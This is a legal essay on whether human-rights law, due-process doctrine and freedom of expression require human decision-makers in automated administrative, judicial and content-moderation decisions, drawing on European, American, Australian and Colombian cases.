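The Italian cases grew out of job transfers for school staff. *Automating Society Report 2020* (Chiusi, 2020) says that an algorithm sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts in 2016. In May 2019 the administrative court of Rome held that software could not take such decisions at all, because humans had to assess the candidates' personal situations.

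Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, disagreed. MediaLaws' *Recent Italian administrative courts' decisions about algorithms and their relevance* describes three 2019 rulings in which the court welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures. The court required that the algorithm be transparent and open to review by the courts, that a human be able to intervene, and that the decision remain attributable to the responsible public body. MediaLaws calls this a U-turn, although the first of the three rulings, in April, came before the Rome judgment.

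The two rulings from December 2019 require a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or rejecting the automated decision, and they use the English phrase "human in the loop". But the judges took this requirement largely from Article 22 of the GDPR, so the rulings do little to show that the older right to be heard contains it. In the April case, the teachers won because nobody could explain how the algorithm had given them their posts.

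These conditions may also be fairly easy to avoid. Benelli's *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (2025) quotes another Council of State ruling, no. 4857, which treats software that only supports a human decision as an ordinary office aid. The Houston district could have described its scores as this kind of support.

France's Constitutional Council came closer to grounding a human role in constitutional law. In 2018 it let agencies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone if they could explain in detail how it worked. But anyone who appealed to the agency had to get an answer that did not rest exclusively on the algorithm, which amounts to human review on request. The Council also barred agencies from basing a decision solely on software that revises its own rules without the agency's control.

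The EU's Court of Justice raised a similar concern in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about software that screens air passengers. EU legislation already required a human to check every match. The Court added that authorities could not use self-learning systems that change the screening criteria without human review. One reason was that passengers might never learn why such a system had flagged them, and so could not effectively challenge the result in court.

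Requiring a human mind can also hurt the person affected. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement, including interest. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office later demanded the interest. Two of the three federal judges sided with the tax office, holding that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The third judge dissented, partly because people need to be able to rely on what agencies send them.

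The latest rulings in Europe concern the reasons for automated decisions. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the credit agency must explain how it weighs each type of data. Like *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the ruling helps people reply but does not give them a human to reply to. Explanations may also be of limited help in replying. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes German research showing that the most popular methods for explaining a model's output cannot reveal whether the output was wrong. An applicant might learn that moving house lowered their score without learning whether it should have.

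### Officials who follow the software's advice

In the UK, the statutory safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, however much the software influences the result. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an older duty provides some of the missing protection.

The duty comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils within a few months. The education secretary doubted that it could do this in time, mainly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock said that decision-makers must ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information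 they need to answer it. The minister had never established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers.

Huq applies this to an official who relies on an AI recommendation. Reading the claimant's file is then not enough. The official's employer should also find out whether the system is suitable and reliable for the task, and should investigate more thoroughly the more heavily officials rely on it. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where the key inputs came from or how good they are.

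The Home Office's use of AI tools in asylum cases may test this argument. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that no one has adequately assessed how two of these tools affect the quality of decisions. A caseworker might handle the documents on the screen correctly and still not know how often a tool makes mistakes.

The duty is not very strict, though. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that authorities mainly decide for themselves how much to investigate. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq would keep it, arguing that information about reliability can become so central that ignoring it is irrational. That argument may succeed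 against an agency that has never tested its software, but probably not against one with a single passable study.

*Tameside* governs only how public authorities inform themselves, so it does not give anyone a right to a human, but it matters for the first premise. Suppose the driver's explanation reaches an official who also sees a fraud score of 93%. If the official does not know how often such scores are wrong, it is hard to see on what basis the official could ever accept the explanation over the score.

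### Paper hearings, fixed rules and software that answers

Many lawful hearings take place on paper. Eldridge got no meeting before the payments stopped, and in *Jussila v. Finland* (2006) the European Court of Human Rights let a tax penalty stand although the taxpayer had been refused an oral hearing. So the right to be heard does not always include a right to speak to anyone. But a person read the written submissions in both cases, so neither shows that a human reader is unnecessary.

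Officials also apply fixed rules. If a pension starts at 67, a claimant aged 66 cannot argue for it, and a clerk would be no more use than a computer. The claimant could usefully object only that the agency has the wrong date of birth, and a website that accepted a birth certificate and recalculated the pension would correct that as well as a clerk. *Regulation issues of algorithmic administrative decisions* (Previti, 2020) quotes Italian rulings from 1994 and 1995 that approved of computers for repetitive work because they were more impartial and did not lose concentration.

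This objection succeeds for rules like the pension age, but few rules are so clear-cut. Someone has to judge whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, or really lives with a partner. English law also limits how rigidly officials may use their discretion. In *British Oxygen* (1971), Lord Reid accepted that a ministry could have a firm policy, provided it was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". Software with fixed inputs cannot do this, because it can only take in the kinds of information its designers anticipated.

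Language models are the most serious challenge to the argument because they can read the driver's message about the bridge, look up road closures, ask for a photograph, lift the suspension and explain why. The first premise concerns whether the outcome changes because of the reason, not whether the decision-maker truly understands it. Whether a reason changes the outcome is easier to test on software than on an official. An auditor can run the same file with and without the message, and then with the message reworded. Removing the message should change the outcome, but rewording it should not.

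The best reply is that considering a reason also means being answerable for the response. If a caseworker writes that there is no evidence of a closed bridge, the driver can ask what the caseworker checked, complain to a manager, and perhaps see the caseworker questioned in court. A model will produce further justifications on request, but unlike the caseworker, it has no job or reputation to lose by being careless, and nobody can hold it responsible.

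This is a good point, but it does not show that a human has to decide every case, because an institution can be answerable too. The Council of State insisted that automated decisions be attributable to a public body, and a court can quash such a decision without finding a caseworker at fault. If that is all answerability requires, human supervision of the system would be enough.

It probably also requires a little more from the agency once the driver disputes the letter. An identifiable person should either stand by the letter or withdraw it, and should have time to do this properly, because the head of an agency that has sent out 100,000 letters cannot defend the one about the bridge until someone looks into it. This argument supports human review on request. It supports a human decision beforehand only when the loss in the meantime would be too serious to repair, which is roughly why the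 families in *Goldberg* got their hearing first.

### Judges

The case for requiring a human is stronger in courts than in agencies. People can ask a judge to review unfair treatment by an agency's software, but they may have nowhere else to go if a software judge treats them unfairly. Fair-trial law also describes judges in human terms. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, meaning their technical competence and moral integrity. The ruling concerned irregular appointments, not software, but it is hard to imagine how a program could be selected for moral integrity.

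The preamble to the EU AI Act states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. The Act takes a similar approach to policing. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* explains that the Act bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use such software to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

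Colombia's Constitutional Court has been the most explicit that the judge who weighs the evidence must be human. Its *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) reviewed a January 2023 judgment that upheld an order sparing an autistic boy's family the fees for his treatment. The judge had copied answers from ChatGPT into the judgment. The Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had settled and justified the outcome before consulting the program. But it said that judges who use AI must disclose it, understand how it works and verify what it produces, and that this judge had not been transparent enough.

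The justices also put some of the same questions to ChatGPT more than a year later. When the judge had asked whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably, the answer recorded in the original judgment was a confident "yes". This time ChatGPT replied that it had no access to case law. Current models are far more capable than ChatGPT 3.5, but it is still sensible to check whether their answers change over time, since a litigant's rights should not depend on when the question is asked.

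Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signed an AI-drafted judgment or the maker of the program is responsible for its errors. The Colombian ruling points to the judge. The justices reasoned that ChatGPT is not a person and so cannot be a co-author, and that judges must account for the origin and suitability of whatever they take from it.

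In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed software a larger role. COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, had rated Eric Loomis a high risk, and the judge mentioned this before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that the formula was secret. The court upheld the sentence, noting that he could at least check the answers and public records that went into the score. But it also ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

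The Wisconsin court tolerated a score that nobody could fully check because a person made the final decision. People also made the final decisions in *Houston*, but the Texas judge was still troubled by a score that nobody could check. *Houston* seems sounder. Langford notes that researchers disagree about whether COMPAS discriminates against African-American defendants. A judge who cannot see the formula has no good way to tell whether it did so in the case at hand, or how far to discount the score.

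Some defences of human judges are vaguer. In *Rhetorical Machines for Human Rights-Based Adjudication*, Gradoni recalls a conference at which a Strasbourg judge argued that machines lack the "human touch". Gradoni answers that courts rely on standard phrases, elaborate procedures and secret deliberation, not simply on the wisdom of individuals. Albie Sachs, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, has admitted that a calm written judgment hides the agitated process behind it. Gradoni argues that if judges may keep that process hidden, people should scrutinise a language model's written reasons and worry less about its internal computations.

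But Gradoni distinguishes striking the right balance between two rights from mastering the rhetoric of balancing, and models have clearly mastered the rhetoric. This is a problem for anyone who wants to be heard, because a fluent reply to an argument is not evidence that the argument could have changed the result. The same is true of a human judge's reply, as Sachs partly concedes, but a judge has to answer for it. Gradoni suggests trying AI assistance first in the out-of-court bodies that settle content moderation disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act, which handle many cases with comparatively low stakes, and does not propose replacing judges.

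## The case that freedom of expression requires human judgement

Freedom of expression limits what anyone may decide about people's speech, whereas the right to be heard helps people respond to a decision. The argument that freedom of expression requires human judgement rests mostly on the word "necessary" in the test courts apply to restrictions on speech.

### Judging necessity in a particular case

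A restriction on speech must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), a case about copyright filters, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained that a proportionate measure must be capable of achieving its aim. If several measures would achieve it, the authorities must choose the one that burdens the right least. The disadvantages must also not be out of proportion to the aim.

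Suppose a government used a hate speech law to order the removal of the "Two buttons" comment. A lawyer could check that the law is clear and has a legitimate aim without seeing the comment, but the other steps depend on what the comment means. If it mocks people who deny the genocide, removing it does nothing to protect Armenians, so the order fails. If it is sincere, a warning label might be enough in a quiet thread but far too little during a campaign of threats. The Rabat Plan of Action, a 2012 test for incitement to hatred by UN-convened experts, covers the political context, the speaker's standing and intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. A classifier that is given only the text has very little information about most of these.

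According to this argument, someone has to weigh the circumstances of the particular post, and a score for how closely it resembles past hate speech cannot replace that judgement. How well current models recognise irony is an empirical question for a later section. There are also legal objections, which do not depend on how good the models are.

Courts do not always require anyone to weigh the individual case. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), a charity wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates, but British law banned all political advertising on television and radio. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. It accepted that a state may apply a general rule regardless of the facts of each case, provided that legislators weighed the interests properly when they made it. If legislators can weigh the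 interests in advance, software could presumably apply the resulting rule. This is plausible for a ban on paid political advertisements, which an official can usually apply without interpreting what the speaker meant. It is much less plausible for hate speech, because legislators cannot decide in advance whether a sentence they have never seen is ironic.

The test also concerns the restriction, not who imposes it. One reply is that the Strasbourg court sometimes finds a violation because nobody weighed the interests at all, without deciding what the outcome should have been. Tuchtfeld (2023) discusses an Austrian case of this kind, over offensive comments about a journalist, where the breach was "the absence of any balancing of the competing interests". In that case, though, human judges in Vienna had failed to do the balancing. The Strasbourg court also repeated its view that a minimum of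 automatic filtering would be desirable, so it evidently sees no contradiction between balancing and filters, at least for clearly unlawful comments.

### Upload filters as prior restraints

A prior restraint stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Historical examples include book licensing, film boards and court orders against newspapers. *The digital prior restraint* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) collects the usual reasons for distrusting prior restraints. They delay publication, and they require the speaker to take the initiative by applying for a licence or asking a court to lift an order. The censor also judges the work in the abstract, guessing at harm that has not yet happened.

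The American Convention on Human Rights bans prior censorship almost entirely, but the European Court of Human Rights allows some prior restraints. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), which concerned newspaper reports about a former spy's memoirs, it held that prior restraints call for "the most careful scrutiny", since even a short delay can make news worthless. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites to block one page, which also made a student's unrelated academic website inaccessible. The European Court found a violation and said that prior restraints need a particularly tight legal framework.

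Upload filters fit this pattern only in part. Vargas Penagos observes that users do not apply for permission and that a filter works immediately, so a post that passes is published with no real delay. Filters resemble the pattern more closely when they wrongly block a post, because the user must then appeal through a procedure that differs from platform to platform, and nobody can see the post in the meantime.

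Filters also operate on a far larger scale than any licensing office did. Vargas Penagos cites Meta's figures for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook in the last three months of 2024. Meta acted on 66.6 million items, and users appealed against 3.1 million of those actions. It restored 1.3 million items after an appeal and only 92,700 without one. The figures are not limited to upload filters, but they suggest that review on request corrects many mistakes, since about 42% of the appeals succeeded. They also suggest that it depends heavily on users, who contested fewer than one action in twenty. If just 2% of the uncontested actions were wrong, that would be nearly 1.3 million more mistakes.

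This is a good argument against filters, but it gives little support to the case for human judgement. People distrusted the officials who licensed books, even though those officials were human. If a platform held every suspect post until an employee had read it, posts would be delayed longer than under a filter that decided instantly. Publishing first and reviewing later protects lawful posts better, even if software does some of the reviewing.

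Vargas Penagos focuses on safeguards. States have a duty to protect speech from private interference, so Vargas Penagos argues that the standards for prior restraints should also guide the filters that platforms adopt voluntarily. Much filtering is voluntary. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content does not oblige platforms to use automated tools, but Meta reports using matching software so that such content "never reaches" its services. Vargas Penagos recommends starting with eleven criteria that one of the judges in *Yıldırım* proposed for blocking orders, including limits on their scope and duration, notice with reasons, and an appeal to a court. Software could meet most of these criteria, but not the appeal.

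### *Glawischnig-Piesczek*: filters without human checks

The CJEU first dealt with the division of labour between filters and people in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (C-18/18), decided in October 2019. A Facebook user had called an Austrian Green politician a "lousy traitor", a "corrupt oaf" and a member of a "fascist party". Austrian courts found this defamatory and ordered Facebook to stop the same statements from appearing again. But EU law forbids states from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post.

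The Court allowed such orders for content identical to the original post and for "equivalent" content. Equivalent content had to convey a message that was "essentially unchanged" (CJEU, 2019) and contain elements specified in the court order, such as the politician's name. Its wording could not differ so much that the platform would have to carry out an "independent assessment" of the content. This limit allowed the platform to rely on automated search tools.

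Keller (2019), in *The CJEU's new filtering case, the Terrorist Content Regulation*, pointed out that if an order may not require the platform to assess content, a court can apparently make Facebook run a filter but cannot make its employees check what the filter removes. A newspaper that quoted the insults to report the lawsuit might then lose its post without any employee reviewing the removal. Keller calculated that a filter with a 0.1% error rate would make 720,000 mistakes a day, because users post over half a million comments a minute. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, also objected to making platforms remove posts automatically "regardless of their context".

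The limit on independent assessment had the sensible purpose of sparing platforms an excessive burden. It also keeps orders narrow, and an order to block a particular insult about a named person is far less dangerous than an order to block defamation in general. The Court still seems to follow this approach. According to Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026), a law firm's note, a June 2026 judgment confirmed that platforms may have to use automated tools against content that is defined narrowly enough, without assessing everything they store.

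### *Poland v Parliament and Council*: when a filter may block

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes platforms such as YouTube liable for infringing uploads unless they have, among other things, made their "best efforts" to keep out works that rightholders have identified. Poland asked the Court to annul this. It argued that platforms could escape liability only by checking every upload before publication, which in practice meant using filters, and that these algorithms would block some lawful content before anyone saw it. Poland also argued that the directive gave platforms "carte blanche" to design their filters, and that a complaint would often succeed only after the content was no longer of interest.

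The Court agreed with much of this. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to filters on the largest platforms. The judges therefore held that Article 17 limited freedom of expression, and that the EU legislature was responsible for the limitation even though private companies ran the filters. They added that safeguards matter even more when an automated process causes the limitation.

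The judges nevertheless dismissed Poland's case in April 2022, because they thought the directive contained enough safeguards. Platforms need only make their best efforts to block infringing works, but they must actually avoid blocking lawful ones. Users must be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, caricature, parody and pastiche. Platforms have to act only on works for which rightholders have supplied the relevant information. Users can complain, and can also go to an out-of-court body or a court. The judges repeated an earlier ruling that any filter that "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

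The most important safeguard for this question is the Court's holding that platforms cannot be obliged to block an upload if finding it unlawful would require them to assess it independently, in light of the rightholder's information and the copyright exceptions. The "Two buttons" comment, which used someone else's cartoon, also illustrates this. A filter can detect the cartoon, but deciding whether the user's version is a parody takes more judgement, so EU law cannot require the platform to block it at upload.

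The Court used the phrase "independent assessment" in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* to protect platforms from too much work, and in the Polish case to protect users from filters. The judges accepted that software is unsuited to hard cases, so they let that material go online rather than requiring a person to review it first. A person becomes involved only if someone complains. The judgment also removes part of Keller's worry, at least for copyright, because the Court counted human review of complaints as a safeguard rather than a forbidden form of monitoring.

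Husovec's *Mandatory filtering does not always violate freedom of expression* (2023) reaches the conclusion in its title and stresses that the legislature is responsible for the quality of the rules for filters. IViR's *(Ir)Responsible Legislature?* (2022), an announcement of a lecture by Husovec, says the risks to speech "cannot be eliminated but must be controlled and minimized". On this reading, a legislature may let machines block speech if it sets proper limits.

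That account of the judgment seems right, but it is unclear how far the reasoning extends beyond copyright. A rightholder can give the platform a copy of a film to compare with uploads, but no such copy exists for hate speech that has not yet been written. A filter for new hateful posts would have to judge meaning in nearly every case, and the Court says platforms cannot be required to do that at upload. The ruling therefore supports mandatory filters mainly where platforms have specific material to match against uploads.

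The judgment also left open how to protect a parody that a filter recognises as a copy. Wolters Kluwer's *The Meaning of “Additional” in the Poland ruling* argues that a complaint procedure is not enough, because the Court described it as additional to the ban on blocking lawful content, and that users should also be able to flag an upload as lawful beforehand. Germany's 2021 implementing statute already works roughly this way. If a user combines a limited part of someone's work with other material and flags the result as, for example, a parody, the platform must normally publish it until someone has decided any complaint. A trusted rightholder can have it blocked sooner, but only after a natural person has checked it and the rightholder has declared that the use is not permitted and does serious commercial harm. A human therefore makes a decision before the upload is blocked, but that person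 works for the rightholder. Impartial natural persons must then decide the complaint.

### What the rules on online speech demand

Like the Copyright Directive, the EU's terrorist content regulation and its general law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), call for human involvement in moderation. The Council of Europe, the body behind the ECHR, did the same in a 2018 recommendation on internet companies, as did David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, in a report on AI that year.

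| Rule or statement | What it asks for | Role for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | Human review of blocking and removal | Human review on request |
| DSA, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be solely automated | Human review on request |
| Terrorist content regulation, Article 5(3) | Human oversight and verification of technical measures | Not specified |
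| Council of Europe recommendation | Human review "where appropriate" | Not specified |
| Special Rapporteur's report | Human review of users' complaints | Human review on request |

The wording of Article 17(9) is ambiguous. The requirement that decisions to block or remove content "shall be subject to human review" could cover every such decision. But the sentence is about complaints, and in the Polish case the CJEU said that any complaint must be subject to human review, so a decision that the user never complains about doesn't need one.

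Article 20 of the DSA covers many more kinds of speech, including the ironic post. Users have at least six months to complain about a removal, a demotion or a suspension. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the target of a sincere insult has the same access to review as the satirist. Small platforms are generally exempt. The article requires somewhat less human involvement than the Copyright Directive, because staff must supervise the decision but need not make it. Software might draft thousands of replies for an employee to approve. The words "not solely" rule out leaving everything to the software, but, as with Article 22 of the GDPR, it is unclear how much the employee must do.

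While Parliament was debating the DSA, its civil liberties committee proposed a stricter rule that would have banned upload filters except against bots and content that a court or qualified staff had already found manifestly illegal. Vargas Penagos reports that the committee also wanted mandatory human review of the filters' removals. The final act contains neither proposal.

The Council of Europe recommends human review "where appropriate", a weak requirement, because of the "current limited ability of automated means to assess context". Its case for human review would be much weaker if automated means became good at assessing context. Kaye made a more fundamental objection to filters in 2019, arguing that pressure on platforms to filter before publication was neither a necessary nor a proportionate response to copyright infringement. Adding reviewers would not fully answer this objection,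 because it is an argument for less filtering.

### Judging posts or judging the system

It may also be impossible for a human to decide on every removal beforehand. Dietrich (2024), in *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks*, argues that the only feasible human control over automated removal of hate speech is to monitor the system's overall activity afterwards, which this report calls human supervision of the system. Dietrich concedes that this does not fully protect individual speakers, but still considers it legitimate because hate speech also suppresses speech. People who expect abuse may stop posting, so others never hear their views. Delay in removing hateful posts therefore also harms freedom of expression. Dietrich would extend the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses to cover this kind of moderation.

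Keller's figure of half a million comments a minute allows a rough test of the claim about feasibility. If a person spent 30 seconds on each comment, Facebook would need 250,000 reviewers at work at any given moment, and over a million in total if each worked 40 hours a week, which is not feasible. If software flagged one comment in a hundred and a person decided only on those, the total would fall to about 10,500, fewer than the roughly 15,000 reviewers Facebook had in 2020. But 30 seconds is not long enough to find out whether an unfamiliar joke about Turkish politics is ironic, and at ten minutes per comment the total would rise to 210,000. Prior human decisions on flagged posts are therefore feasible mainly if they are too hasty to be meaningful.

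However, Dietrich's thesis is too strong if it means that individual review is never feasible. The DSA already requires individual review on request, and users appeal a small enough share of decisions that the number of reviews stays manageable.

In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) goes further and questions whether the individual post is the right thing to judge. Douek's example is Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical masks, which was meant to stop profiteering. The company's software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals but let some scammers' advertisements through. Some mistakes are inevitable at that scale, and Douek argues that the useful questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kind of error to prefer. Douek calls the older approach, in which the individual speaker's interest dominates, "posts-as-trumps".

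Suppose 10,000 of a million posts are hateful. On a strict setting, a filter removes 9,000 of them along with 5,000 lawful posts. On a lenient setting, it removes 6,000 hateful posts and 500 lawful ones. The strict setting therefore removes 3,000 more hateful posts but also 4,500 more lawful ones. Which setting is proportionate depends on how much harm those 3,000 hateful posts would do, so the strict setting might be right for threats during a riot and wrong for ordinary insults. Reading any one post, however carefully, will not settle the choice. The people who choose the setting are making a judgement about necessity, and that judgement affects far more speech than any moderator does.

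EU law partly follows this approach already. The DSA requires all but small platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. In the Polish case, the Advocate General, who advised the Court, would have ruled out filters for any type of work where they produced a significant rate of false positives. Neither the Advocate General nor the Court gave a figure.

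But the right to freedom of expression belongs to individuals. If the satirist's comment is one of the 500, a reasonable error rate may justify running the filter, but it does not show that removing this comment was necessary. The satirist can accept Douek's point about the system and still demand a correction. Douek's approach is a better guide to which filters a platform may use than to what the platform owes people whose comments are wrongly removed. The right supports giving those people an individual review with reasons. As with the right to be heard, whether a human must conduct the review depends mainly on whether software can understand the context and who is accountable for the result.

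### The cost to moderators

A right to human review also means somebody has to look at the material. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a suit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former workers. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. They were examined for a lawsuit against the company, so they may not be typical.

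How much flagged material moderators must view depends on the role the law gives them. If a person must decide before the platform acts, moderators see everything the software flags, including material that nobody would dispute, whereas review on request exposes them only to what users contest. Once someone has identified an image, matching software can spare people from viewing it repeatedly.

Sparing moderators from reviewing known images of child sexual abuse is an easy choice. Keller notes that in many countries such material has no lawful use in any context, so a human check before blocking would harm the moderator and protect almost no legitimate speech. The choice is harder for footage of killings, because the same video may be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another, and a moderator would have to watch it to tell which.

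## The case for a separate right to a human decision

The arguments from the right to be heard and from freedom of expression both weaken as software improves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, similarly think that defending human judgement as a way to catch the machine's errors is plausible for now but will "wear thin as technology evolves".

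They and others therefore look for a reason to require a human decision-maker even if software decides better. The main candidates are dignity, role-reversibility, mercy and responsibility. A hard case for all of them is a ride-hailing company whose fraud software reads every explanation and never suspends an honest driver. When the software suspends a driver who did cheat, does the company owe that driver a human decision?

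### Dignity

Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, objects that algorithms reduce people from "unique moral agents" with feelings and aspirations to a technical set of data. The European Commission had earlier raised the same concern about the "data shadow".

This objection concerns how a decision-maker handles information more than what the decision-maker is. A caseworker who fills in a points table without looking at the claimant also treats the claimant as data, while a language model that reads the claimant's four-page letter takes in much that the table leaves out. Shany, an international lawyer, also stresses that machines feel no empathy or compassion, a point that careful reading does not answer. But the law can only make an official do things such as read a file and give reasons, and it cannot make the official feel anything.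 A right to a human decision would therefore guarantee the claimant a decision-maker who is capable of compassion but might not feel any.

Shany's second argument, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, does not depend on how well the machine works. Whoever can decide another person's fate stands above that person in a hierarchy. If a machine decides, some people may conclude that society ranks machines above them. A chance to opt out, or to appeal to a human, would reaffirm their standing.

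This would apply even to the perfect fraud software. But motorists obey traffic lights without feeling outranked by them, presumably because they see a road authority behind the light. Managers likewise chose the fraud software and can switch it off, so the driver is subject to their power, not the software's. The driver may still feel insulted, with some reason, because the managers did not think a person's livelihood was worth ten minutes of an employee's time. This seems to be the best version of the dignity argument. It also explains why the argument weakens as the stakes fall, since people don't expect ten minutes of attention for a parking ticket.

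Shany would similarly limit the proposed right to significant decisions about matters such as immigration status, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment. It would not cover special offers or the content of social media feeds, and states could probably automate tax calculations and parking tickets if people had an effective appeal.

If a machine's authority were degrading in itself, an automatic mortgage approval would degrade the borrower as much as a refusal, which hardly anyone believes. Human review on request avoids this problem, because borrowers do not appeal against approvals. Even Shany, a prominent advocate of the right, accepts that an accessible and effective appeal to a human could satisfy it without a prior human decision.

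Shany acknowledges that some people would rather deal with a machine. Someone who has to explain a gambling debt, for example, may find it less humiliating to type it into a form than to tell a bank clerk. Shany would generally respect that choice, but not always in criminal cases or life-and-death medical decisions. Courts have occasionally protected dignity against the wishes of the person concerned. In 1995 France's highest administrative court let a mayor ban "dwarf-throwing" at a nightclub, although the performer wanted to keep the job. If courts applied the same reasoning to medicine, patients might have to give up a more accurate diagnosis to protect a dignity they do not feel they are losing.

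### Role-reversibility

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue from democratic equality that those who decide should be "susceptible, reciprocally, to the impact of decisions". A juror who convicts someone of fraud could one day be the defendant, and the defendant could have been the juror. This role-reversibility, they say, gives judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it an act of self-rule, in which citizens judge one another. They suggest, half-jokingly, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, since a program cannot go to prison.

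The requirement concerns the judge's position, regardless of the judge's feelings, so an unsympathetic juror meets it and a robot that expressed perfect sympathy would not. This makes the argument stronger than the one from empathy. It also supports a prior human decision more clearly than any other ground does, because a conviction is supposed to be the jury's own judgment, and a right to complain about a computer's verdict would not give the defendant that. The argument covers favourable decisions too, since an acquittal is as much an act of self-rule as a conviction.

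The idea fits less well outside the jury room. An asylum officer will almost certainly never seek asylum from the country they work for, yet few decisions seem to need human judgement more. The employee who suspends drivers may never have driven for the company, and the two do not govern each other as fellow citizens, so role-reversibility gives the cheating driver little help. The moderator who removes the satirist's comment may well have a Facebook account and be subject to the same rules, but that would be a strange basis for the removal's legitimacy.

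Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other goals, which AI judges might achieve in another way. If it is valuable because jurors who could be defendants do not convict lightly, designers could perhaps make software just as reluctant to convict. To resist this argument, a defender of role-reversibility has to hold that judgment by equals matters in itself.

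That position is coherent, and many people probably feel this way about juries. But citizens also govern themselves by electing a legislature that sets tax rates, and no fellow citizen has to approve each person's tax assessment. The most likely reason self-rule would require a citizen to decide every verdict but not every tax assessment is that verdicts involve judgement and tax calculations mostly do not. This distinction excludes most trivial decisions and limits the argument to a fairly small group of serious ones.

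### Mercy

Suppose the driver admits to padding one fare after a month with almost no work, and asks the company to show mercy and overlook it. The right to be heard doesn't help, because the driver has no defence to offer.

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate". UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of Brennan-Marquez's February lecture, indicates why. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, so legal rules cannot fully explain it. If the company programmed its software to excuse every first offence by a driver who was behind on rent, drivers in that position could claim that they deserved to be excused. If the software excused one driver in 20 at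 random, that would be a lottery rather than mercy.

This argument is persuasive against software that applies fixed rules. But a language model could read the driver's story and let the matter go without following any rule its designers wrote. Whether that would count as mercy depends on whether mercy must come from someone who could have been in the driver's place. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably say it must, since they hold that role-reversibility facilitates mercy. The lecture summary makes a more cautious claim than the 2023 article, only that the merciful side of judgment will be "far harder to automate". That claim is easier to defend, but it may be only a temporary reason for keeping a human decision-maker.

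Mercy is also an awkward basis for a right. If nobody deserves mercy, nobody is entitled to it, and people can claim at most a chance to ask someone who can grant it. Clemency usually comes after judgment, as when a governor commutes a court's sentence. Human review on request would therefore provide that chance, which would matter only to people who had received an unfavorable decision.

A company might still reasonably hesitate to offer such leniency. Suppose that, among guilty drivers, an employee excuses 30 of 100 who write fluent English and 10 of 100 who do not. A driver's livelihood would then depend partly on how they write. The company could treat the two groups equally by ending all leniency, but it would then suspend 40 more drivers.

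### Responsibility

*Challenges to Fundamental Human Rights in the age of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Laulhé Shaelou and Razmetaeva, 2024) calls for humans to control automated decisions and be "ultimately responsible" for them, and treats human withdrawal from such decisions as a red line. Shany describes the difficulty as a problem of "many hands", meaning that so many people and companies contribute to an AI system that it is hard to find one who is accountable for the harm it does. Italy's 2025 AI law addresses this by leaving final responsibility with the public official or judge who uses the software.

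An institution can also answer for a decision, as the Italian Council of State requires of public bodies. But a company cannot be ashamed of what it did, and some people who suffer an injustice want to hear someone admit that they made the wrong decision.

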